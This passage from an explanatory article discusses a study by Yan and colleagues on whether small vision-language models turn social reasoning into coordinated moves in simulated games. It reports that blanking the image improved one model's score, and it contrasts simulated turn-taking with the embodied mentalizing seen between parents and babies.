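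Perception also caused errors. When the researchers replaced the image with a blank one, one 8-billion-parameter model became much better at moving towards the reward in cooperative games. Its score in one condition rose from 0.04 to 0.56 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that Marie's path pointed to the right box in every trial. Removing the picture can't have improved the model's understanding of the other character, so the picture had probably been interfering with its choice of moves.

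The researchers conclude that social reasoning in language does not reliably carry over into coordinated behaviour in the models they tested. Their results support this for small open models, and they say larger ones might do better. The results don't show that the models' verbal reasoning about the other character was empty, because a model could reason correctly about that character and still fail to act on its reasoning.

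### Commands in place of a body

Even perfect scores in these simulated rooms would not amount to the embodied mentalizing that psychologists measure in parents. Marie's facial expression is a pair of numbers, and she moves by choosing one of eight directions. The agents in the shared house take turns issuing commands, such as to open a fridge, and the simulation carries out the movement.

A parent and a baby adjust to each other while both are still moving. But in Yan and colleagues' game, the second character can respond to Marie only after she has finished her move, and the score depends on which box opens. A system could win by walking to the correct box whenever its goal was to help, without adjusting to how the other character moved.
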